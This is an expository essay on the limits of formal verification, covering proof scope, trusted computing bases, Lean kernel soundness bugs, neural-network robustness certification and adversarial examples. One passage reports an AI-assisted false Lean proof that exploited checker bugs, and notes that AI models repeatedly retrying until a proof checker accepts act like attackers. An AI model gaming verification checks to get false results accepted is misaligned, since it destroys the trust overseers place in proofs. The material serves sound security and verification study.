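"Formally verified" can mean that somebody has proved a whole program correct, or only that somebody has proved that a few of its functions never crash. Anyone relying on the claim needs to find the theorem behind it and answer five questions:

1. Which code does the theorem cover? The rest is ordinary unproved code.
2. Which property does it establish? It helps to look for a useless or dangerous program that would also have the property.
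3. For which inputs does it hold? There may be limits on the size of the input, or on the order in which other programs call the code.
4. What is in the trusted computing base? This is everything the proof assumes to be correct without proving it, such as the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker.
5. Has anybody checked the whole proof for the version in use?

### Code that nobody proved

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. One of the main theorems comes to this:

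```
for every sequence of bytes shorter than 1 gigabyte,
and for every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

This theorem would also be true of a program that returned all data unchanged, without compressing it. Other proofs cover the compression method and the checksums.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The experimenter gave the code to Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation in case the model gave up on learning of the proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files modeled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

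One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records how large its contents are, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip program checks the recorded size first.

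The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, which is part of the trusted computing base. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It calculates this sum using 64 binary digits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may copy in far more data than fits. An overflow of this kind also broke the factorial program and binary search. This one affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, regardless of what people had proved about their programs.

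The clean result for the verified code is less impressive than it looks, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. Like most fuzzing, the test could also have missed wrong answers.

Csmith, the tool that compares C compilers, provided better evidence in 2011, since it detects wrong results as well as crashes. According to kirancodes.me, it found bugs in CompCert's unverified code for reading C programs, but none in the verified code that optimizes them. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar pattern in three verified distributed systems, which run on several machines at once. Most of the bugs they found came from where verified code met unverified code.

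The cryptographic library HACL* has a longer record. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that its verified source code generates about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, which come with another 1,800 lines of supporting C. In nine years of use, people found mistakes in the specifications twice. More often, they found bugs in the 1,800 lines, for example when they ran the library on machines that its makers had not tested. (Bhargavan helped to build HACL*, so he is describing his own work.)

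### One use out of many

A theorem may cover the right code but only one way of using it, as each OSS-Verify proof covers only the order of calls in one fuzz harness. In the library that Lim and colleagues invented, one read is safe but two are not. Its reading function works roughly like this, where size is the length of the data and pos is how far the program has read:

```
read(buffer, len):
    if pos ≥ size:  return 0
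    if len > size:  len = size
    copy len bytes of the data into the buffer, starting at pos
    pos = pos + len
```

The second test should compare len with size − pos, the amount of data left. The proof succeeds because the harness reads only once, when pos is 0 and size − pos equals size. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, pos is 40 at the second read. Since len is still less than 64, the function copies bytes 40 to 79, and the last 16 are past the end of the data. Reading twice is a correct use of the function, because functions like this exist to let programs read data in pieces.

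Lim and colleagues propose a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and its value, and the harness skips any operation that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening. A proof that this harness never crashes covers every sequence of calls the harness allows. The proof can't succeed for the faulty library because it requires that pos never exceed size, and the second read violates this by moving pos to 80. The harness still has only one piece of data open at a time, so it would miss a bug that needs two open at once.

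Someone who uses a real library can compare the functions its harness calls with the ones their own program calls. The zlib harness that Lim and colleagues examined calls 58 percent of the functions the library makes available to other programs, while the one for pupnp, a networking library, calls less than 1 percent. A harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

### Limits on the input

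Many theorems hold only for data up to a certain size. The limit is 1 gigabyte for the lean-zip theorem and 64 megabytes for the OSS-Verify theorems. Users need to know whether the program rejects larger data or processes it without the guarantee.

In bounded model checking, the limit applies to loops and data structures. The tool follows each loop for a set number of passes and checks every input that stays within that limit. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, measured how many bugs such proofs catch. They wrote 73 small proofs of memory safety for parts of four embedded operating systems, then put back 89 memory bugs previously found in those parts.

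The proofs detected 66 of the 89 bugs, or 74 percent. They caught another 8 only after the researchers raised the limits, and missed 10 because the tool ran out of memory. A successful proof of this kind can therefore miss the type of bug it is meant to rule out. Each proof also relies on assumptions about the rest of the program, such as the greatest length that another function will pass on. But the proofs took only 87 minutes to write and 61 seconds to run on average, and they exposed 19 new bugs.

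### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 two companies argued publicly about what verification had achieved for libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen wrote in Rust. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method of exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, a standard method of signing messages. Both are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. To prove parts of the library correct, Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs.

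In November 2025 the programmer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two machines. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) traces the fault to unverified fallback code for ARM processors that lack a certain instruction. This code passed on the wrong values, which led to incorrect keys and invalid signatures. Cryspen fixed the fault in the next version.

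Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) criticized Cryspen for not announcing this bug while advertising "the highest level of assurance". It also described other bugs, all in unverified code. One was in a related library, hpke-rs, which numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter returned to zero and the numbers repeated, which can let an attacker read the messages. The program's check for this could never detect it, because it compared the counter with a number larger than the counter could reach.

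Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on February 12, 2026, that verification doesn't make a library free of bugs, and that Cryspen's repositories list the modules it has verified and the properties it has proved about them. He admitted that he had introduced the ARM bug himself, in code that never ran on the newer machines he used for testing. He described libcrux as a young, pre-release library and advised people to ask its developers about its guarantees before using it. The company had also started making its documentation more precise. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one.

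Symbolic Software objected that his reply left out four of the six known flaws, including the counter. Cryspen did cover one of the four, a crash caused by a malformed message, in an advisory it published the same day. The text in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with reporting it first. (Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and copying its fixes, but that is one side's account.)

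Symbolic Software then took up Bhargavan's invitation and reported three mistakes in the specifications and proofs. The simplest is in the ML-KEM specification, where one step has to round 3329 × x / 2^d to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and rounds down:

```
the standard:         (3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d,  rounded down
Cryspen's version:    (3329 × x + 1664) / 2^d,     rounded down
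```

The first mistake was using the number 1664, which is right for the reverse calculation, where the divisor is 3329. Somebody had apparently copied it from there. If x is 0 and d is 4, the standard gives 0 and Cryspen's specification gives 104. The second mistake was a missing step in the specification of encryption. In both cases the Rust program followed the standard and only the specification was wrong. The third mistake was a lemma stating that certain numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single binary digit.

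A proof checker should have exposed all three. It can't prove a false lemma, or that a program agrees with a specification that gives different answers. According to Symbolic Software, the checker never examined these proofs. The build settings made it accept some modules without proof and skip slow ones by default, and no automated run turned on the full check. The documentation still listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification of all the code before it enters the repository.

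The two sides also seem to mean different things by "verified code". None of the three mistakes is in code that runs, so Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code could still be true of the program itself. Kobeissi (2026) includes the specifications and proofs in the term in *Verification Theatre*. He counts 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits and whether they ran the proofs automatically. His paper is a preprint, and both companies sell security services.

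The unverified ARM code did more harm than the specifications to people who had already used libcrux, because it produced wrong keys. The skipped proofs matter more for later versions, since the automatic check would accept a bug if a programmer introduced one into those modules.

### What the proof takes on trust

Bhargavan lists the Rust compiler, hax and F* among the things that users of libcrux have to trust. Every verified program has a list like this, even if nobody has written it down. In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* extended the criticism to hax itself.

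Lim and colleagues list three main things that the OSS-Verify proofs depend on. The harness and the theorem have to express what people mean by "correct". The mathematical models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux have to match the real ones. Finally, the Rocq proof checker has to work, along with the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the computer it runs on. The models cover only single-threaded programs. Most laptops and phones use other types of processor, so they run different machine code from the code in the theorem.

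A proof checker is usually small and experts examine it closely, but it can still have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody had proved or disproved it. Lean's kernel, which is its proof checker, accepted the proof. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in Rust.

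In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length the explanation from Lean's developers. Lean relies on checking that each expression has the right type, so that nobody can, for example, put a number where the logic requires a proof. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it made an auxiliary version that left out any parameter the definition did not use, so it never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter. A user could supply an expression of the wrong type and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The part of Lean that people normally use rejects such expressions, so whoever wrote the proof had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel.

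Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression in the proof. A fix for nanoda had come out a week earlier, but the proof had passed an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Since the same proof could exploit both bugs, Lean (2026) advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

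Using two separately written checkers is still worthwhile, because a false proof has to get past both. Their bugs would very rarely coincide by chance, but an AI model that keeps trying until the checkers accept its proof is more like an attacker than a source of random mistakes. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases. A notice on Openwall's mailing list quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

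Patrick Hulin had found another bug that summer with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on July 22 (Lean, 2026). It was less serious, because an attacker who could use it already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The August release notes (Lean, 2026) list fixes for at least five bugs that could let false statements through, including these two. Two of the five could also fool comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an outside checker.

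A proof checker can also accept a false proof without a bug in its kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole string. The optional command native_decide lets a user run compiled code and treat the answer as proved. Trail of Bits evaluated the same expression both ways to prove that an empty string equals a nonempty one, then used that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

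Using native_decide adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Anyone can see this by listing the theorem's axioms in Lean, which will include an extra one. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days. A mismatch like this could also cause trouble without producing a false theorem. Someone might prove a program correct from the logical definition and then run the compiled version, which behaves differently.

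*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports bugs that let false results through in three proof checkers and five automatic solvers. A user can check a counterexample that a solver finds, but has nothing to check when the solver reports that none exists. Philipp therefore had solvers write out their reasoning in a form that small, verified checkers could confirm. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for this system, and people reviewed only the specifications.

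Each program in the system comes with a "trust manifest", which lists everything the user still has to trust and why. A tool searches the code for steps that bypass the proof and rejects the program if any are missing from the list. When Philipp tested the system with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules had six leaks that needed fixing. The system also can't check whether a specification is right.

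### Proofs and physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can show that a program will work on a physical computer. A proof starts from assumptions about what each instruction does and establishes what follows from them. But people can find out whether a particular machine behaves as assumed only by observing it, and never with complete certainty. A proof about the RISC-V model, for example, is no evidence that the model describes the processor correctly.

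Supporters of verification can accept this and reply that proofs still remove most bugs from the code they cover. The tests of CompCert and the record of HACL* support them. Bhargavan writes that in several projects over a decade, large verified components stayed free of bugs while bugs kept appearing in the unverified code around them. Much of this evidence comes from people who build verified software. Amusuo and colleagues measured the effect directly for one kind of bug and a weaker kind of proof. Once they had raised the limits, the proofs caught 83 percent of the bugs they had put back.

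Fetzer's argument is also a reason to keep testing verified programs. A test uses the real compiler and machine, so it can reveal a false assumption in the proof. Both sides in the libcrux dispute agree on this. Bhargavan considers testing and manual review just as essential for verified libraries as for others, and Symbolic Software suggests that testing on more types of machine might have caught the ARM bug before release.

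An assessor who wants to be 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous bugs has to estimate the chance of mistakes that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of a dangerous mistake at 3 percent in the specification, 3 percent in the unproved code and 3 percent in the trusted computing base. The chance of at least one such mistake is at most 9 percent, whether or not the mistakes are related, so the assessor can be at least 91 percent sure. If nobody has tested the unproved code and the chance of a dangerous mistake there is 20 percent instead, the assessor can't be more than 80 percent sure, even with a flawless proof of everything else.

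## Judging an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", to an image. Today it is usually a trained neural network. The code that runs the network is ordinary software, so engineers can test it or prove it correct in the usual ways. But the label an image gets depends mostly on millions of numbers that no programmer chose, and nobody can write down the correct label for every possible image.

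### How training works

A computer stores a color photograph as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A neural network passes these values through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In a very common design, the unit then passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Engineers call this step ReLU, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The final layer gives each label a score, and the program picks the label with the highest score.

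The weights start out random, so the first labels are no better than guesses. Training then repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The training program runs the network on some images that people have labeled.
2. It calculates a penalty, which is high when the correct labels got low scores.
3. For every weight, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the penalty.
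4. It moves every weight a small step in the better direction.

Afterwards, developers measure the network's accuracy on a test set of labeled images that they kept out of the training.

Mistakes in such a network are hard to repair. If it labels a pedestrian as a lamppost, there is no faulty line of code to find, because the label depends on a huge number of weights combined. Developers can add similar images to the training data and train again, but this also changes weights that affect the labels of other images, so the network can start to mislabel images it used to get right.

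### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Two short conditions were enough to specify sorting. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define, in terms of the 150,528 values, when an image shows a pedestrian. No single value means anything by itself. The pedestrian may be near or far away, in a black coat or a yellow one, or half hidden behind a car. Turning the camera slightly changes almost every value without changing the right answer, yet erasing a distant figure changes the answer by altering only a few dozen values. A formula that handled all this would itself be a pedestrian detector, and people would have nothing to check it against. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that individual pixels have no meaning that a specification could use, and that goals such as "do not harm humans" are often too ambiguous to formalize.

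The labeled examples therefore stand in for the specification, but they give the right answer only for the images in the collection. There are 256^150,528 possible images of this size, a number with more than 362,500 digits, and a test set usually contains a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of them. Most of the others look like random noise and will never come out of a camera, but a camera could still produce far too many to list. Examples can also leave requirements unclear. If the collection contains no children on scooters or posters of people, nobody has decided whether those count as pedestrians.

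A test set can still be used to estimate the failure rate if its images are a random sample of the images the classifier will be given. If the classifier labels 95 percent of 10,000 such images correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 94.6 and 95.4 percent. If it labels all 10,000 correctly, the 3/r rule supports an error rate below 3 in 10,000. Even that may not be good enough for a car. At 3 errors in 10,000, a classifier that labels 30 camera images a second would make a mistake about every two minutes on average, although the mistakes would tend to come in bursts because successive images are similar.

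### When the images change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. It causes errors because training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the labels of the training images. If most of the pedestrians in those images are on sidewalks in daylight, the network's scores for "pedestrian" may come to depend on sidewalks and daylight. A test set from the same collection has the same pattern, so it won't reveal the errors that appear when somebody crosses a highway at night.

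Traffic signs provide a measured example. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained a small network on photographs of German signs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list its accuracy as 96.45 percent on German test images, 88.17 percent on Belgian ones and 81.50 percent on Chinese ones. Eraşcu and Postovan had removed the foreign signs with no German equivalent, so the network had trained on every type of sign in the test. Its error rate was still five times as high in China as in Germany. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the German test covers 43 types of sign and the Chinese one only 15 of them.)

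A shift can happen even when people try to avoid one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They followed the original collectors' procedures as closely as they could, but classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images.

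The models that did best on the old test images also did best on the new ones, so Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder, not because developers had spent years tuning their models to the old ones. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical bias in how the new images were selected. On either account, a difference that the collectors had tried to prevent changed the measured accuracy by more than ten points.

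An assessor can reduce this problem by testing the classifier on images from the place and cameras it will be used with. Cobb and Mills likewise advised drawing tests for ordinary software from its expected pattern of use. An assessor who tests only on images collected in summer will still learn little about accuracy in snow.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network labeled correctly and searched for very small changes that would produce a different label. The altered images looked the same to a person, but the network labeled some of them, including one of a school bus, as an ostrich. Many also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so an attacker may not need a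 copy of the target network.

The search works much like training, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. For each of the image's 150,528 values, a program calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the penalty, then moves it slightly in that direction.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, and two colleagues proposed an explanation of why such small changes are enough. Suppose a unit has 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Somebody changes every input by 1/255, a single step of brightness, which nobody would notice. The effect on the unit's sum depends on how they choose the directions:

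```
at random:              about √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015
to match each weight:         150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9
```

Changes chosen by an attacker all push the sum the same way and have almost 400 times the effect of random changes, which mostly cancel out. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

The most widely studied defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. For 98 of these models, the attacks may change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The most robust of the 98 labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28 percent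 under attack. The 98 models average 87.49 percent without an attack and 53.44 percent with one.

ImageNet is harder, even though the attacks are allowed to change each value by only 4 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for models from the same ranking on 1,000 ImageNet images. Eleven models published between 2020 and 2024 classified 69.6 to 79.1 percent of the images correctly without an attack and 38.8 to 53.6 percent under AutoAttack. Bunzel's comparison also ends with models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

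Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the robust models were on average less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. If nobody has a reason to attack a classifier, this defense may cause more errors than it prevents. In these tests, the attacker can alter every pixel, which a person putting stickers on a road sign can't do.

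A model that classifies an image correctly under AutoAttack's four attacks might still misclassify it under a fifth, so the best CIFAR-10 model's score of 75.28 percent is the most it could get against a perfect attacker.

### Proving something about a network

To rule out every attack of a given size, researchers prove local robustness, the property that a classifier's label stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. If distance means the largest change to any single value, the specification for an image x is:

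```
for every image y whose values each differ
from those of x by at most ε:
    label(y) = label(x)
```

This is a partial specification that doesn't require defining a pedestrian. Like a metamorphic test, it compares the outputs for related inputs, but a proof covers all those inputs at once. Even if ε is a single step of brightness, there can be 3^150,528 such inputs.

Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because a network like this always stops after a fixed number of calculations. A tool can settle the question if it has enough time. A tiny network shows why that can be a long time:

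```
output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)
x1 and x2 can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6
```

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.3. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Here x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.2. So does the second, so the output is at most 0.4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows both units to give 0.2 at once, which can't happen because the first is positive only when x1 is larger than x2, and the second only when x2 is larger than x1.

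Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

```
if x1 ≥ x2:  output = (x1 − x2) + 0 ≤ 0.2
if x1 < x2:  output = 0 + (x2 − x1) ≤ 0.2
```

The output is therefore never more than 0.2, which proves that the requirement holds. It reaches 0.2 when one input is 0.6 and the other is 0.4.

A unit is undecided if its sum can be either positive or negative for the allowed inputs. Once a tool has assumed a sign for every undecided unit, the ReLUs disappear and the output is a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. But each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so n of them can require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

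Good tools need far fewer cases because they start with better bounds. Instead of a range, they can use a straight line that the ReLU never rises above. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for both units gives:

```
0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.1 = 0.2
```

The inputs cancel out, and the tool gets the exact answer without splitting anything. In larger networks the lines usually give only a loose bound, so the tool splits on one undecided unit at a time and drops a case as soon as its bound is good enough.

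No such improvement is likely to make every network easy to verify. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. One standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". A network can represent this problem by using 0 for false and 1 for true, with one unit per clause that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Deciding whether the network can reach a certain output is then the same as deciding whether all the clauses can be true at once.

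### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026 eleven teams took part, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported for the year before. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them by proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The figures of Ladner and colleagues show how much its success varied:

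| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
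| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters (the numbers set by training, mainly the weights) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allowed a change to only one pixel, which leaves most units decided. Transformers, a newer design, contain operations more complicated than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the transformers for the competition, deliberately kept them small. One transformer on the ImageNet list above has 22.8 million parameters, 300 times as many as the competition's transformers. The people who proposed the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer cases removed the easiest ones, which makes the results for those cases look worse.

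Verifying small networks has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, using a graphics processor, typically took about two seconds to find a proof and a third of a second to find a counterexample.

For image classifiers, the most useful figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, used the best recent methods to train networks to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was 35.49 percent with changes of up to 8 steps and 66.04 percent with changes of up to 2 steps. The network with the 8-step result labeled only 57.19 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.6 percent for the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison.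 Anyone who needs a classifier for this task currently has to choose between one that withstands the known attacks on 75 percent of images, without a proof, and one that has a proof for 35 percent but mislabels many more unaltered images.

The tools are part of the trusted computing base, and in the competition eight of the 13 gave at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one. The worst total, 955 incorrect results, came from a tool with a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its makers had built it in two months with Claude Code. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a real network rounds its results, so a borderline case can turn out differently on an actual computer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program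 can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses a statistical test instead of a proof about the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the network on each one and returns the most common label.

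An attacker who changes the original image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies with a given label can't change by much. If a share p of the copies get the winning label, where p is more than half, Cohen and colleagues proved that this label stays the winner for every image within this distance:

```
distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
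```

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99 percent, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. This is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The program can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If 30,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/r rule gives 95 percent confidence that p is above 99.99 percent, which corresponds to a distance of 3.7σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 10 million copies of each image. More noise also increases the distance, but it makes the images harder to recognize.

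Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 percent of ImageNet test images against changes up to a distance of 0.5. Within that distance, an attacker could change one color value in one pixel by half its full range, or change all 150,528 values by about a third of one brightness step each. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network thousands of times for each image, not to the network by itself.

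### What a robustness proof leaves out

Local robustness means that a classifier's label doesn't change when the image changes slightly, even if the label is wrong. A classifier that labels every image "pedestrian" is therefore perfectly robust at any distance. Certified accuracy deals with this by counting only images that the classifier labels correctly, but a person must have supplied the correct labels. A tool might prove that the label for a new image on the road is stable, but there is no human label to check it against.

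Each proof also covers only small changes to one image, and most real changes are much larger. A light fog that moves every value a tenth of the way toward white raises a black pixel from 0 to about 25, three times the largest change allowed in the CIFAR-10 tests. If the camera turns enough to shift the picture sideways by one pixel, a value at the edge of a dark coat against a white wall can change by almost 255. A new object, such as a second pedestrian, changes thousands of values by large amounts.

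Researchers can describe some real changes directly instead of limiting how much each pixel can change. One set of cases in the competition covers a camera that moves or turns in a room, and gives the range of values that the movement could produce in each pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these 100 cases, but the camera moved by around a hundredth of a millimeter or turned by around 0.00025 degrees.

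Another approach is to put a second network in front of the classifier to draw the images. In a set of cases by Feiyang Cai and colleagues, the drawing network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. The other network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification can then avoid mentioning pixels and just require the estimate to be close to the original distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases, finding counterexamples in 12. But a proof covers only the pictures that the drawing network can produce, and testing is needed to find out whether those resemble real roads.

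### Networks that do have a specification

Some networks avoid the problem because each of their inputs has a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, developed for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, take five numbers, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers can state requirements in these terms. For example, if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

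Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind. A proof of one covers every combination of inputs in a region and needs no sample image. The ten properties are only a partial specification, but the networks were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes that lists the scores for a large number of situations. Engineers can therefore use the table as a full specification at the points it covers, though they would still have to validate it.

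With only five inputs, a tool can divide the whole input space into small regions and check each one. Yujie Yang and colleagues do something similar for networks with two to six inputs that certify the safety of simple control systems. The properties being checked must hold for every permitted state. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, half of them by finding a counterexample.

These results show that neural networks can be specified and verified when the inputs are few and meaningful, so image classifiers are difficult mainly because their inputs are images. The ACAS Xu networks receive a distance and a direction that other equipment has measured. If a camera and a classifier supplied those numbers instead, the proof about the advice would still be valid, but it would depend on a classifier that nobody could write a specification for.

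## Judging a machine that moves through an uncontrolled environment

A self-driving car runs image classifiers as one part of a larger system. To judge the car, people have to look at what it does with the labels the classifiers produce and what happens to the car as a result.

### From sensing to action

The car repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar record the surroundings. (Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light.)
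2. Perception software detects objects, gives each one a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and tracks it from one moment to the next.
3. Prediction software estimates where each object will go.
4. Planning software chooses a path and a speed that keep the car away from those places.
5. The car steers, brakes or accelerates. This moves it to a new position, where its sensors record something different.

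A wrong label early in this chain can cause errors in every later step. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a parked car, it will predict that the object will stay still, and the planner may then choose a path that would be sensible if that prediction were correct.

A self-driving car's mistakes change what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one test image has no effect on the next. A car that points one degree off course at 45 mph drifts sideways by about 35 centimeters a second, which slightly changes every image it records from then on. Usually the new images show the drift and the car corrects it. But the car may drift into a position that few of its training images came from, such as halfway onto the shoulder. It has then in effect caused its own distribution shift, and its perception may be worse there, which leads to further errors. Testers can't discover this by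 replaying recorded drives, because the recorded images don't change when the software steers differently.

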